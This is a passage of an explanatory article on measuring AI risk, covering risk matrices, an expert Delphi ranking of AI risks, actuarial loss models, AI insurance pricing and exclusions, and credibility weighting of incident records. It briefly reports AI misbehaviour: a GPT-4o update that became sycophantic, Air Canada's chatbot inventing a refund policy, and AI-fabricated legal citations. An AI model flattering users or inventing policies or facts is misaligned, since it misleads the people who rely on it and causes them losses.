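Matrices also distort decisions about safeguards. Suppose a likelihood grade covers 5% to 25%, and two harms would each cost $1 million. A safeguard that cuts the first harm's likelihood from 24% to 6% reduces the expected loss by $180,000 but leaves the grade unchanged. A safeguard that cuts the second harm's likelihood from 5.1% to 4.9% reduces the expected loss by only $2,000 but lowers the grade. A manager judged on grades would buy the second safeguard.

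### An expert ranking of 24 AI risks

Averaging grades causes a similar problem, as a survey of AI experts shows. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Experts rated only risks in their own area, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

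For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional AI safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. The scale described ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
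| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

The survey has no grade for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Catastrophic originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey thought this too low, and some risks already cost more than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion and chose not to add a sixth grade, which would have made the survey harder to answer. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss, such as from a risk that costs $10 billion a year over the study's five years, had to choose between severe and catastrophic.

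The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, reordered by the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
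| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The five risks with the highest mean severity are practically tied on that measure. When risks are ranked by chance of catastrophe, competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing each other) falls from joint first to fourth, and some risks outside the top five overtake false information. The study estimates the chance of catastrophe at about 17% for AI misalignment and about 14% for governance failure, although neither is in the top five by mean severity.

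Mean severity hides these differences because it is itself a likelihood-times-severity score. It multiplies each grade's number by its probability and adds the results. This treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, although the first is a difference of hundreds of billions of dollars and the second less than a million.

Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm. Another has a 25% chance each of minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. If these four grades are scored from 2 to 5, both risks have a mean severity score of 3.5. But if the grades stand for typical losses of $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion, the first risk has an expected loss of about $505 million and the second about $250 billion, roughly 500 times as much.

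If each catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the expected loss from catastrophes is $215 billion for dangerous capabilities and $128 billion for false information. The first figure is 68% larger, while the two risks' mean grades differ by about 1.5%. All the lower grades together add less than $1 billion to either figure, so on this money scale, ranking by chance of catastrophe is almost the same as ranking by expected loss, as long as the catastrophes are of similar size.

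The new order is still uncertain because the intervals overlap, even those for dangerous capabilities and false information, and because different groups of experts rated different risks. The experts were also AI specialists rather than forecasters with a track record, so their probabilities may well be too high.

Comparing average severity also misses much of what the safeguards achieve. Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by a fairly similar amount for every risk (0.36 to 0.53 points), but the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, to 7%, and by about two fifths for power centralisation, to 11%. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation)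 and all 24 were at least 5%.

The study also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most, which gave a different order again. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (chosen by 26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

### Are matrices worth keeping?

Defenders of risk matrices accept most of these criticisms. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, lists Cox's points and agrees that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, but only to start staff discussions about what could go wrong, not to make the decision. Defenders usually argue that matrices are cheap, that anyone can understand them, and that careful design can correct their faults.

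Risk matrices save less work than they seem to. To put a risk in a "1% to 5%" row, someone has to judge that its probability is in that range, and writing down "about 3%" takes no longer and keeps more information. This weakens the common defence, reported by Wall, that matrices are the only option when numerical data are scarce. Purely verbal grades such as "likely" do save effort, but people interpret them very differently.

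There is also little evidence that risk matrices help people decide. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve risk management decisions, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested comprehension in two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, who compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short text. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on the harder comparison questions and people with the text scored 7.2, but the difference was not significant.

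In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that each grade meant five times as much as the one below. Some participants saw the grades labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the new ones. The participants were ordinary people judging one or two risks, so the result might not hold for professionals with a full register. But Sutherland and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, against 93% for linear ones. The new labels also correct the arithmetic, because a risk with grades 5 and 1 (625 × 1 = 625) now gets the same score as an equal risk with grades 3 and 3 (25 × 25 = 625).

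Another fix is to choose the colours by rule. Cox required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that no small increase in both likelihood and severity turn a green risk red without passing through another colour, and that equal risks get the same colour at the red and green extremes. On a three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all these rules, and it makes the whole left column and bottom row green. If both axes run evenly from 0 to 1, the bottom row of a four-by-four grid covers every probability below 25%, so even a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, the highest figure in the Delphi study, would be green.

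Logarithmic axes avoid this, and Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) argues that they separate hazards better when sizes vary widely. The UK government uses them in its register of national emergencies and published a new edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page gives the likelihood grades as under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25% and over 25%, so a 21.5% chance gets the second-highest grade. The impact scale is also logarithmic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, and the matrix's boxes grow with it. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* reports that people in the study by Sutherland and colleagues got 11 of 18 comparisons right using a matrix with growing boxes and labels up to 625. For AI, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes likelihood levels that are each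 ten times the one below and a table that converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, so users don't have to multiply grades.

The table shows how much careful design improves ranking, measured by whether each method correctly orders two risks drawn at random. The calculation uses a five-by-five grid where every grade covers a tenfold range and risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The colour method rates totals up to 4 green, 5 to 7 yellow, and 8 or more red. The last column uses only risks with totals from 5 to 7, where likelihood tends to fall as severity rises.

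| Method | All risks: right / wrong / tied | Totals 5 to 7 only: right / wrong / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Add the grades | 85% / 1% / 14% | 64% / 2% / 34% |
| Multiply the grades | 87% / 5% / 8% | 69% / 16% / 15% |
| Three colours | 61% / under 1% / 39% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

When likelihood and severity are unrelated, even multiplied grades rank risks fairly well. The methods differ mainly in the middle band, where multiplying gets about one pair in six wrong. Multiplying produces fewer ties than adding, but it separates risks whose grades have equal sums arbitrarily, so about half of those extra rankings are wrong. The colours cannot rank risks within this band, and many of the entries that managers argue about will be there, since most organisations fix frequent, severe risks and ignore rare, minor ones.

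Adding grades can still put two risks in the wrong order when their totals differ by one. If each grade runs from its value in the first table up to the next value, a risk with a frequency of 0.09 a year and a loss of $900,000 has a total of 4, while one with a frequency of 0.11 a year and a loss of $110,000 has a total of 5. Yet the first has an expected loss of $81,000 a year and the second $12,100. Such reversals occur in about one in 24 pairs with neighbouring totals and never when totals differ by two or more. A team that keeps a matrix should therefore add grades on logarithmic scales and treat neighbouring totals as ties. To break those ties, it needs the original estimates, which it can multiply directly.

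## How do actuaries combine how often and how much?

Actuaries, who work out risks and prices for insurers, also start by multiplying average frequency by average severity. They then calculate how far one year's total losses could differ from that average, a figure that risk registers rarely include. An insurer needs this figure to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and any company needs it to know which harms it could survive.

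### The collective risk model

Insurers' standard tool is the collective risk model, also called the frequency-severity model. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, describe it as common to all lines of insurance. It treats the year's total loss, *S*, as the sum of *N* separate losses:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Both the number of events *N* and the size of each loss *X* are uncertain. Suppose first that exactly *n* events happen. The average total is then n × E[X], where E[X] is the average loss per event. If the losses are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the variance of the total is n × Var[X]. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)

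Now let the number of events vary as well. The average total becomes

E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

which is the expected loss. The variance has two parts, because a year can be bad if the losses are unusually large or if there are unusually many of them:

Var[S] = E[N] × Var[X] + Var[N] × E[X]²

The first part comes from variation in the sizes of the losses, and the second comes from variation in their number. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, their number *N* follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

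The company from the earlier examples expects to lose $200,000 a year from its support assistant's refund mistakes (4 a year at $50,000 each) and another $200,000 a year from takeovers of its agent platform (0.004 a year at $50 million each). Suppose the refund mistakes now vary in size, with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $200,000.

Refunds: 4 × 200,000² + 4 × 50,000² = 1.7 × 10¹¹, so the standard deviation is about $412,000

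Takeover: 0.004 × 0 + 0.004 × 50,000,000² = 10¹³, so the standard deviation is about $3.2 million

The takeover's yearly total is nearly eight times as spread out as that of the refunds, although the averages are equal. The formula also shows that about 94% of the variance in refund losses comes from the sizes of the mistakes. Halving the number of mistakes would lower the standard deviation to about $292,000, while making every mistake cost exactly $50,000 would lower it to $100,000. A cap on the refunds that the assistant can promise would therefore steady the company's losses more than halving the assistant's error rate.

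The model assumes that the losses are independent, that they come from the same distribution, and that their size does not depend on their number. The last assumption can fail because weak companies tend to have both more incidents and worse ones. Awiszus and colleagues cite evidence of this in hacking breaches. Suppose half of a group of companies have 6 incidents a year at $80,000 each and the other half have 2 at $20,000. Multiplying the average of 4 incidents by the average company severity of $50,000 gives $200,000, but the true average loss is $260,000. Averaging severity over incidents instead of companies gives $65,000 and therefore the correct average loss, though the estimate will still be wrong for each individual company.

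Only the variance formula requires the losses to be independent of each other. Expected loss stays the same even if every loss happens on the same day, so a register ranked by expected loss doesn't show whether its risks are connected.

### Simulation and the exceedance curve

A standard deviation is a poor summary of a risk that costs nothing in most years and $50 million in a few. Actuaries therefore usually work out the whole distribution of yearly totals, often by simulation:

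1. Draw a number of events for one year from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw a size for each event from the severity distribution.
3. Add the sizes to get the year's total.
4. Repeat for, say, 100,000 simulated years.
5. For each level of loss, count the share of years that reached it.

The results of step 5 form the exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a year's total losses reach each level. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve is similar, but it counts single events by size instead of adding up the year's losses.

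The simulation must cover many years because rare events appear in few of them. A run of 1,000 years would contain about four takeovers and could easily contain one or eight, while a run of 100,000 years would contain about 400.

To draw the curve for the refunds, an analyst must choose a distribution for their sizes. Suppose 24 in 25 mistakes cost about $9,200, and the other one, where customers share the false promise online, costs about $1.03 million. These figures give the same mean and standard deviation as before, and they are simple enough that the analyst can calculate the curve without simulation.

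| Yearly loss of at least | Refund mistakes | Platform takeover |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 31% | 0.4% |
| $1 million | 15% | 0.4% |
| $2 million | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| $3 million | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| $50 million | almost 0% | 0.4% |

Which risk ranks first depends on how much the company can afford to lose. If losing $500,000 would put it in trouble, the refunds are far more likely to cause such a loss. If it can absorb a $10 million loss, only the takeover threatens it. The average yearly loss from refunds is also misleading, because in 85% of years none of the costly mistakes happens and the total is typically about $35,000.

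Reducing the curve to one point can hide a risk completely. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (Chong, Linders and colleagues, 2023) defines Value-at-Risk, which bank and insurance rules use to set capital, as the loss that a year's total stays at or below with a chosen probability. At 99.5%, the level in EU insurance rules, the refunds have a Value-at-Risk of about $2.1 million. The takeover has a Value-at-Risk of zero, because the chance of a takeover in any year is below 0.5%. A better measure for rare disasters is the average loss in the worst years, often called tail value-at-risk. Over the worst 0.5% of years, the takeover costs $40 million on average.

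### When one fault causes many losses

Suppose 100 companies each use an AI agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures come from separate faults, such as one company's badly written instructions and another's careless permissions, they are independent. If they come from a common cause, such as a defect in a model that all 100 agents use, all the agents fail together. The last column in the table shows a mixture, where each agent has a 0.9% chance of failing from its own fault and a 0.1% chance of failing from a shared one.

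| | Separate faults | One common cause | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Chance of no failure | 37% | 99% | 40% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

All three cases have the same expected loss, but ten or more failures are about 130,000 times more likely with a common cause than with separate faults. The mixture is probably the most realistic case and the hardest to recognise from experience, because in an ordinary year it looks almost the same as separate faults, with one or two failures or none. Only a tenth of each agent's risk is shared in the mixture, but that tenth accounts for almost all of the chance of a mass failure.

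Awiszus and colleagues describe models with a looser link between events, in which the failure rate varies at random for everyone at once. For example, suppose 100 companies each average 4 refund mistakes a year, but all average 2 in years when the underlying model is good and 6 in years when it is bad. The standard deviation of a single company's losses rises only from $412,000 to $424,000, but for an insurer that covers all 100, it rises from $4.1 million to $10.8 million.

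Awiszus and colleagues sort cyber risks into three types, which fit AI agents well:

- Idiosyncratic risks affect one company independently of the others. An example is an agent with more access than it needs.
- Systematic risks come from a weakness that many companies share, such as a defect in a common model.
- Systemic risks spread from one company to another, as when malicious instructions pass between agents.

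The collective risk model handles the first type directly, and the second if analysts add a shared factor. The third requires contagion models like those used for epidemics.

Shared weaknesses matter a great deal for AI because many products run on a few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the foundation models that businesses build on. A bank, a hospital and a retailer might look like unrelated risks to an insurer, but their agents could all be the same model with different instructions. Human staff also make similar mistakes, but a single model update can change all of these agents on the same day. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering, and the company withdrew it a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

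Trout and colleagues also give reasons why a shared fault might do less damage than the market shares suggest. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies patch faults quickly. But backups help little against a weakness common to all current models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that works on every one. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. The estimated chance of a mass failure is therefore a judgement, and the 0.1% in the table is only an illustration.

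The same problem exists inside a single company. If twelve products run on one model, the risk register usually has a separate entry and likelihood for each. The company should add an entry for a fault in the model itself, with the combined harm across all twelve products as its severity, and remove the shared part from the other entries to avoid counting it twice. This addresses events that happen together, which is a different problem from estimators making the same mistakes.

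### How insurers price AI risk in 2026

An insurer normally estimates frequency and severity from past claims. Chong and colleagues modelled cyber losses using a database of 103,061 incidents, the earliest from 1987. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there are no records of fully settled claims yet. According to Trout and colleagues, public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, attribute this to the lack of any consistent system for tracking what AI incidents cost. Insurers cannot use the severity grades in public trackers in place of dollar costs, because a frequency cannot be multiplied by a grade such as "Level 3".

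Trout and colleagues propose a formula that works without a claims record. It calculates expected loss as severity × probability × usage, where probability and usage together give the frequency. The insurer then multiplies by factors for the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk of losses that hit many customers at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin.

Suppose a customer's agent handles 2 million tasks a year, one task in 100,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $20,000. The expected loss is 20 failures × $20,000 = $400,000 a year. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in finance and 1.25 for shared faults gives $600,000, and a 20% profit margin raises the premium to $750,000.

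Each of the three core inputs has a substitute for claims data:

- Severity comes from similar incidents without AI. An employee who copies protected text creates much the same legal cost as a chatbot that does it. Testers who try to make the system fail also show how bad the worst case could be, although the formula needs the average loss, so putting in the worst case would make the premium far too high.
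- Probability comes from performance evaluations, where testers run the system on simulated tasks and count the failures.
- Usage comes from a direct measure, such as the number of requests sent to the model, because revenue and staff numbers say little about how much work a company gives its agents.

Simulated failures have an advantage over claims because they describe the current version of the customer's own system. Trout and colleagues expect claims records to go out of date quickly, since the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Credibility theory addresses how much weight a short record still deserves. But simulations are weak evidence about rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 simulated ones, and the tests may leave out whatever makes real customers' tasks go wrong.

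The record of nuclear insurers is somewhat encouraging. With very little data, they estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000. Trout and colleagues attribute the insurers' accuracy partly to their engineers and site inspections. But reactors changed slowly, so the insurers' knowledge stayed useful for longer than knowledge of an AI agent is likely to.

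Several companies already sell cover of this kind. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes four approaches:

- Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. It has done this since 2018.
- Armilla AI bases its decisions on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems.
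- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) first certifies a system by running thousands of simulated attacks on it, then insures it.
- Testudo uses data on AI lawsuits, which are still few.

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for small US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

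Xu and colleagues tested a more detailed approach, in which the insurer prices each task from the log of what the agent did and what the customer had at stake. On a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $569 per task, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. The simulation generated losses from fixed rules, so the small error shows that the method can reproduce those rules, but real claims may be much less orderly. Flat pricing made customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. In a real market, the overcharged customers would leave.

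Their premium also includes a charge for bad years, made up of a markup on the expected loss plus a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the two risks above, that average is about $1.3 million for refunds and $4 million for the takeover. With a 20% markup and a 5% share of that average, the yearly premium is about $307,000 for the refunds and $440,000 for the takeover. The insurer charges more for the takeover because it has to keep more money available to cover it.

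There is some evidence that AI incidents are becoming less frequent per use but more severe. AIUC's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, the number of incidents roughly quadrupled, but the rate per use fell by about 80%. The largest claims grew from a dispute over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented to lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues warn that the index data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. Many of the examples are lawsuits, which show what claimants want rather than what insurers will pay.

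### Why insurers are writing exclusions

Most insurance for AI losses today is silent cover from ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, according to Trout and colleagues, so insurers have mostly collected no premium for it. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports similar findings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, who read insurers' regulatory filings. They directly identified the insurers that exclude AI, but inferred by elimination which ones were silent.

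Insurers have begun to end this ambiguity by excluding AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policy wording for US insurers. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising harm from general liability coverage when they arise from generative AI. The second excludes only advertising harm, which includes defamation, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

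Some exclusions go much further. The insurer W. R. Berkley's version covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Read literally, it could remove cover for a car accident if the driver's employer had planned the route with AI. But insurers that have permission to use such exclusions may not use them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Nobody will know how widely insurers use them until more policies come up for renewal.

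Lack of data is one reason for the exclusions, but an insurer can often handle that by charging more and setting low limits. Claims that share a cause are harder to handle. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, and its investors want an 8% yearly return on the money it holds in reserve.

If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 10 a year, and a $25 million reserve will cover every claim in all but about one year in 50,000. The reserve costs $2 million a year, or $2,000 a policy, so the insurer breaks even at about $12,000 a policy. If a single fault would trigger all 1,000 claims, the insurer needs a $1 billion reserve, which costs $80 million a year and raises the break-even price to about $90,000 a policy. The expected loss is $10,000 a policy in both cases.

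Selling more policies solves the problem only when claims are independent. With 1,000 independent policies, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of about $3,100, and with a million policies it falls to about $100. With one shared fault it stays at about $99,500 however many policies the insurer sells. Xu and colleagues prove the general result: if a shared failure happens with probability *q*, the variance of the average loss approaches

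q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

and never gets any smaller. The insurer can reduce it only by covering less, through limits, exclusions or reinsurance, or by passing the risk to the government.

This explains why the newer AI policies also have gaps. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider, and they report that limits currently reach only about $50 million. This exclusion makes the remaining risks close to independent, so the insurer can charge $12,000 instead of $90,000. But it leaves the customer uninsured against the one event that would hit all its products at once, so the customer should keep that event in its risk register at full severity even if it has bought AI insurance. The exclusion may also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs nobody can tell whether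 the model or the customer's setup caused a loss.

Some people in the industry think warnings of this danger are overblown and partly a campaign to sell new AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The suspicion is reasonable, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a lead author who works for AIUC, which sells such policies. But Trout and colleagues judge the risk of correlated losses to be low or manageable at present, and the arithmetic of shared faults is valid regardless of who presents it.

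For companies that make AI models, the common cause of losses is their own product. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share offering warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that no single insurer may have the capacity for a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the losses could also be beyond insurers' expertise. Because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, the warning is no evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is some evidence about the limits of the insurance market. Anthropic had already run into those limits when its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's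 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also given some unlimited indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses), which could bring losses from many customers back to one company.

Some proposed remedies need government help. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market. Trout and colleagues want governments to cover the largest losses, alongside a mutual fund owned by AI developers. They compare the situation to the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which stopped large construction projects until the government stepped in. They think private insurers could offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, and almost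 none above that.

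## How far should a thin incident record move an estimate?

The calculations so far used given frequencies. In practice a company has to estimate them, usually from a short record of its own and a longer one from similar products. Suppose similar chatbots average 2 harmful incidents per million sessions. One of the company's products has had no incidents in 500,000 sessions, and another has had nine in a million. Estimating their rates as 0 and 9 per million ignores the role of luck, while using the group's rate of 2 for both ignores the only evidence specific to each product.

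Actuaries combine the two sources using credibility theory:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. A low Z means the record is too small to be very informative, even if every entry is accurate. The textbook chapter *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces the method to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on workers' compensation insurance.

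### How many incidents make a full record?

Mowbray's version, limited-fluctuation credibility, starts from the size at which a record can stand alone, with Z = 1. The usual standard is that the observed count should have a 90% chance of being within 5% of its long-run average. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, derives the number of incidents this takes:

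1. Assume that the count follows a Poisson distribution. If its average is N, its standard deviation is √N.
2. When N is large, the count is within 1.645 standard deviations of its average 90% of the time.
3. Set that margin equal to 5% of the average: 1.645 × √N = 0.05 × N.
4. Solve for N: (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

A record of n incidents, where n is less than 1,082, gets a weight of √(n / 1,082), so 270 incidents get a weight of 0.5. US tax rules apply this formula to deaths in pension plans. A plan with fewer than 100 deaths gets no weight and must use the official mortality table.

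*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives two cases that require even more incidents. If incidents cluster, so that the variance of the count is twice its mean, the standard doubles to 2,164. For total cost instead of frequency, the standard is 1,082 × (1 + the squared ratio of the standard deviation of a loss to its mean). The refund mistakes in the earlier example had a mean loss of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $200,000, so the standard would be 1,082 × 17, or about 18,400 mistakes, which would take 4,600 years to collect at four a year.

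Most classes of AI incident have far fewer than 1,082 recorded incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, and 75 incidents with self-driving cars over about ten years.

Two clearly defined classes have met the standard, though. One is court decisions about material that AI invented, such as citations of cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 such decisions by December 2025, from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reported that the database had 1,398 by May 2026 and more than 2,000 by November. But courts wrote about 90% of the first 712 in 2025, so there is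 no steady rate to estimate. The count also cannot be converted into a rate per filing, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI.

The other is crashes of self-driving cars, which companies must report to the US road safety regulator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They also estimated that the distance driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Pooling the two years gives 1,558 crashes, enough for full credibility, and a rate of about 6.4. That is nearly a fifth above the 2025 rate, although the standard is supposed to keep the error within 5%. The formula assumes that the rate stays the same while incidents accumulate, which is rarely true of AI systems.

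The 5% margin is also much stricter than incident triage requires. If an estimate within 50% is good enough, the same calculation gives (1.645 / 0.5)² ≈ 11 incidents. Many teams grade likelihood in tenfold steps, so 11 recent incidents are enough to be useful to them.

Limited-fluctuation credibility does worse with clean records. If n is the number of observed incidents, a product with none gets Z = 0, whether it has run for a thousand sessions or a billion. The method also treats the group average as fully reliable and doesn't account for how much the members of the group differ.

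### Weighting a record by how much the group varies

Bühlmann's version, from 1967, does consider it. The weight is

Z = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of observations, such as months of use, and k is a ratio of two variances. The numerator is how much a single observation varies by luck around its own product's true rate, averaged over the group. The denominator is how much the true rates differ from one product to another. If all the products have nearly the same true rate, k is very large and the group average gets almost all the weight, because any difference between records is probably luck. If the true rates differ widely, k is small and a short record counts for a lot. In practical terms, k is the number of observations at which a product's own record and the group average get equal weight.

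A month with 2 million sessions is better evidence than a month with 50,000. The Bühlmann-Straub version therefore replaces n with exposure, such as the number of sessions, and measures k in the same unit.

The calculation is simplest if incidents follow a Poisson distribution and the true rates in the group follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. Suppose the group average is 2 incidents per million sessions and k is 1 million sessions. The estimate is then

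(2 + incidents) / (1 + millions of sessions)

The group average works like an extra record of 2 incidents in 1 million sessions, which the company adds to the product's own.

| Own record | Own rate per million | Z | Estimate per million | 90% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use yet | none | 0 | 2 | 0.36 to 4.7 |
| No incidents in 0.5 million sessions | 0 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.24 to 3.2 |
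| Nine incidents in 1 million | 9 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 8.5 |
| No incidents in 10 million | 0 | 10/11 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.43 |

The clean half-million sessions lower the estimate by a third. The nine incidents nearly triple it, but leave it well below the observed rate of 9, because a record that high probably includes some bad luck. (The same pull towards the average corrects the top of a ranked list.)

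*An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) links the two methods with a rule of thumb that the full-credibility standard is about eight times k, with k converted to a number of incidents. Here k is 1 million sessions, or 2 expected incidents, so the matching standard is about 16 incidents. A standard of 1,082 incidents implies a k of about 135 incidents, which suits a group whose true rates have a standard deviation of about 9% of the average. In this example, the standard deviation is 71% of the average. Rates for AI products with different tasks, users and safeguards surely vary by much more than 9%, so 1,082 is the wrong standard for them.

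The formula in the example counts the nine incidents as nine separate pieces of evidence, but if they share a cause, such as one faulty update, they are closer to a single event. The gamma distribution may also be too narrow. It gives a product in this group only a 1 in 93 chance of nine or more incidents in a million sessions, so a company that sees several such products should doubt the assumption. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Loss Frequencies from Mixtures of Negative Binomial and Poisson Counts*, argue that insurers often have groups in which a few members have far higher rates than the rest. In such a group, the formula pulls the worst product's estimated rate too far towards the average.

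### "It has never happened"

People often give a harm the lowest likelihood grade because it has never happened to them, but a lack of past incidents doesn't justify that grade by itself. If the true rate is r per session, the chance of no incidents in n sessions is e^(−rn), which equals 5% when rn is about 3. So after n sessions without an incident, a company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

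For the product with 500,000 incident-free sessions, the upper limit on the incident rate is 6 per million, three times the group average. Its record is consistent with a good product, but a bad one could easily have the same record.

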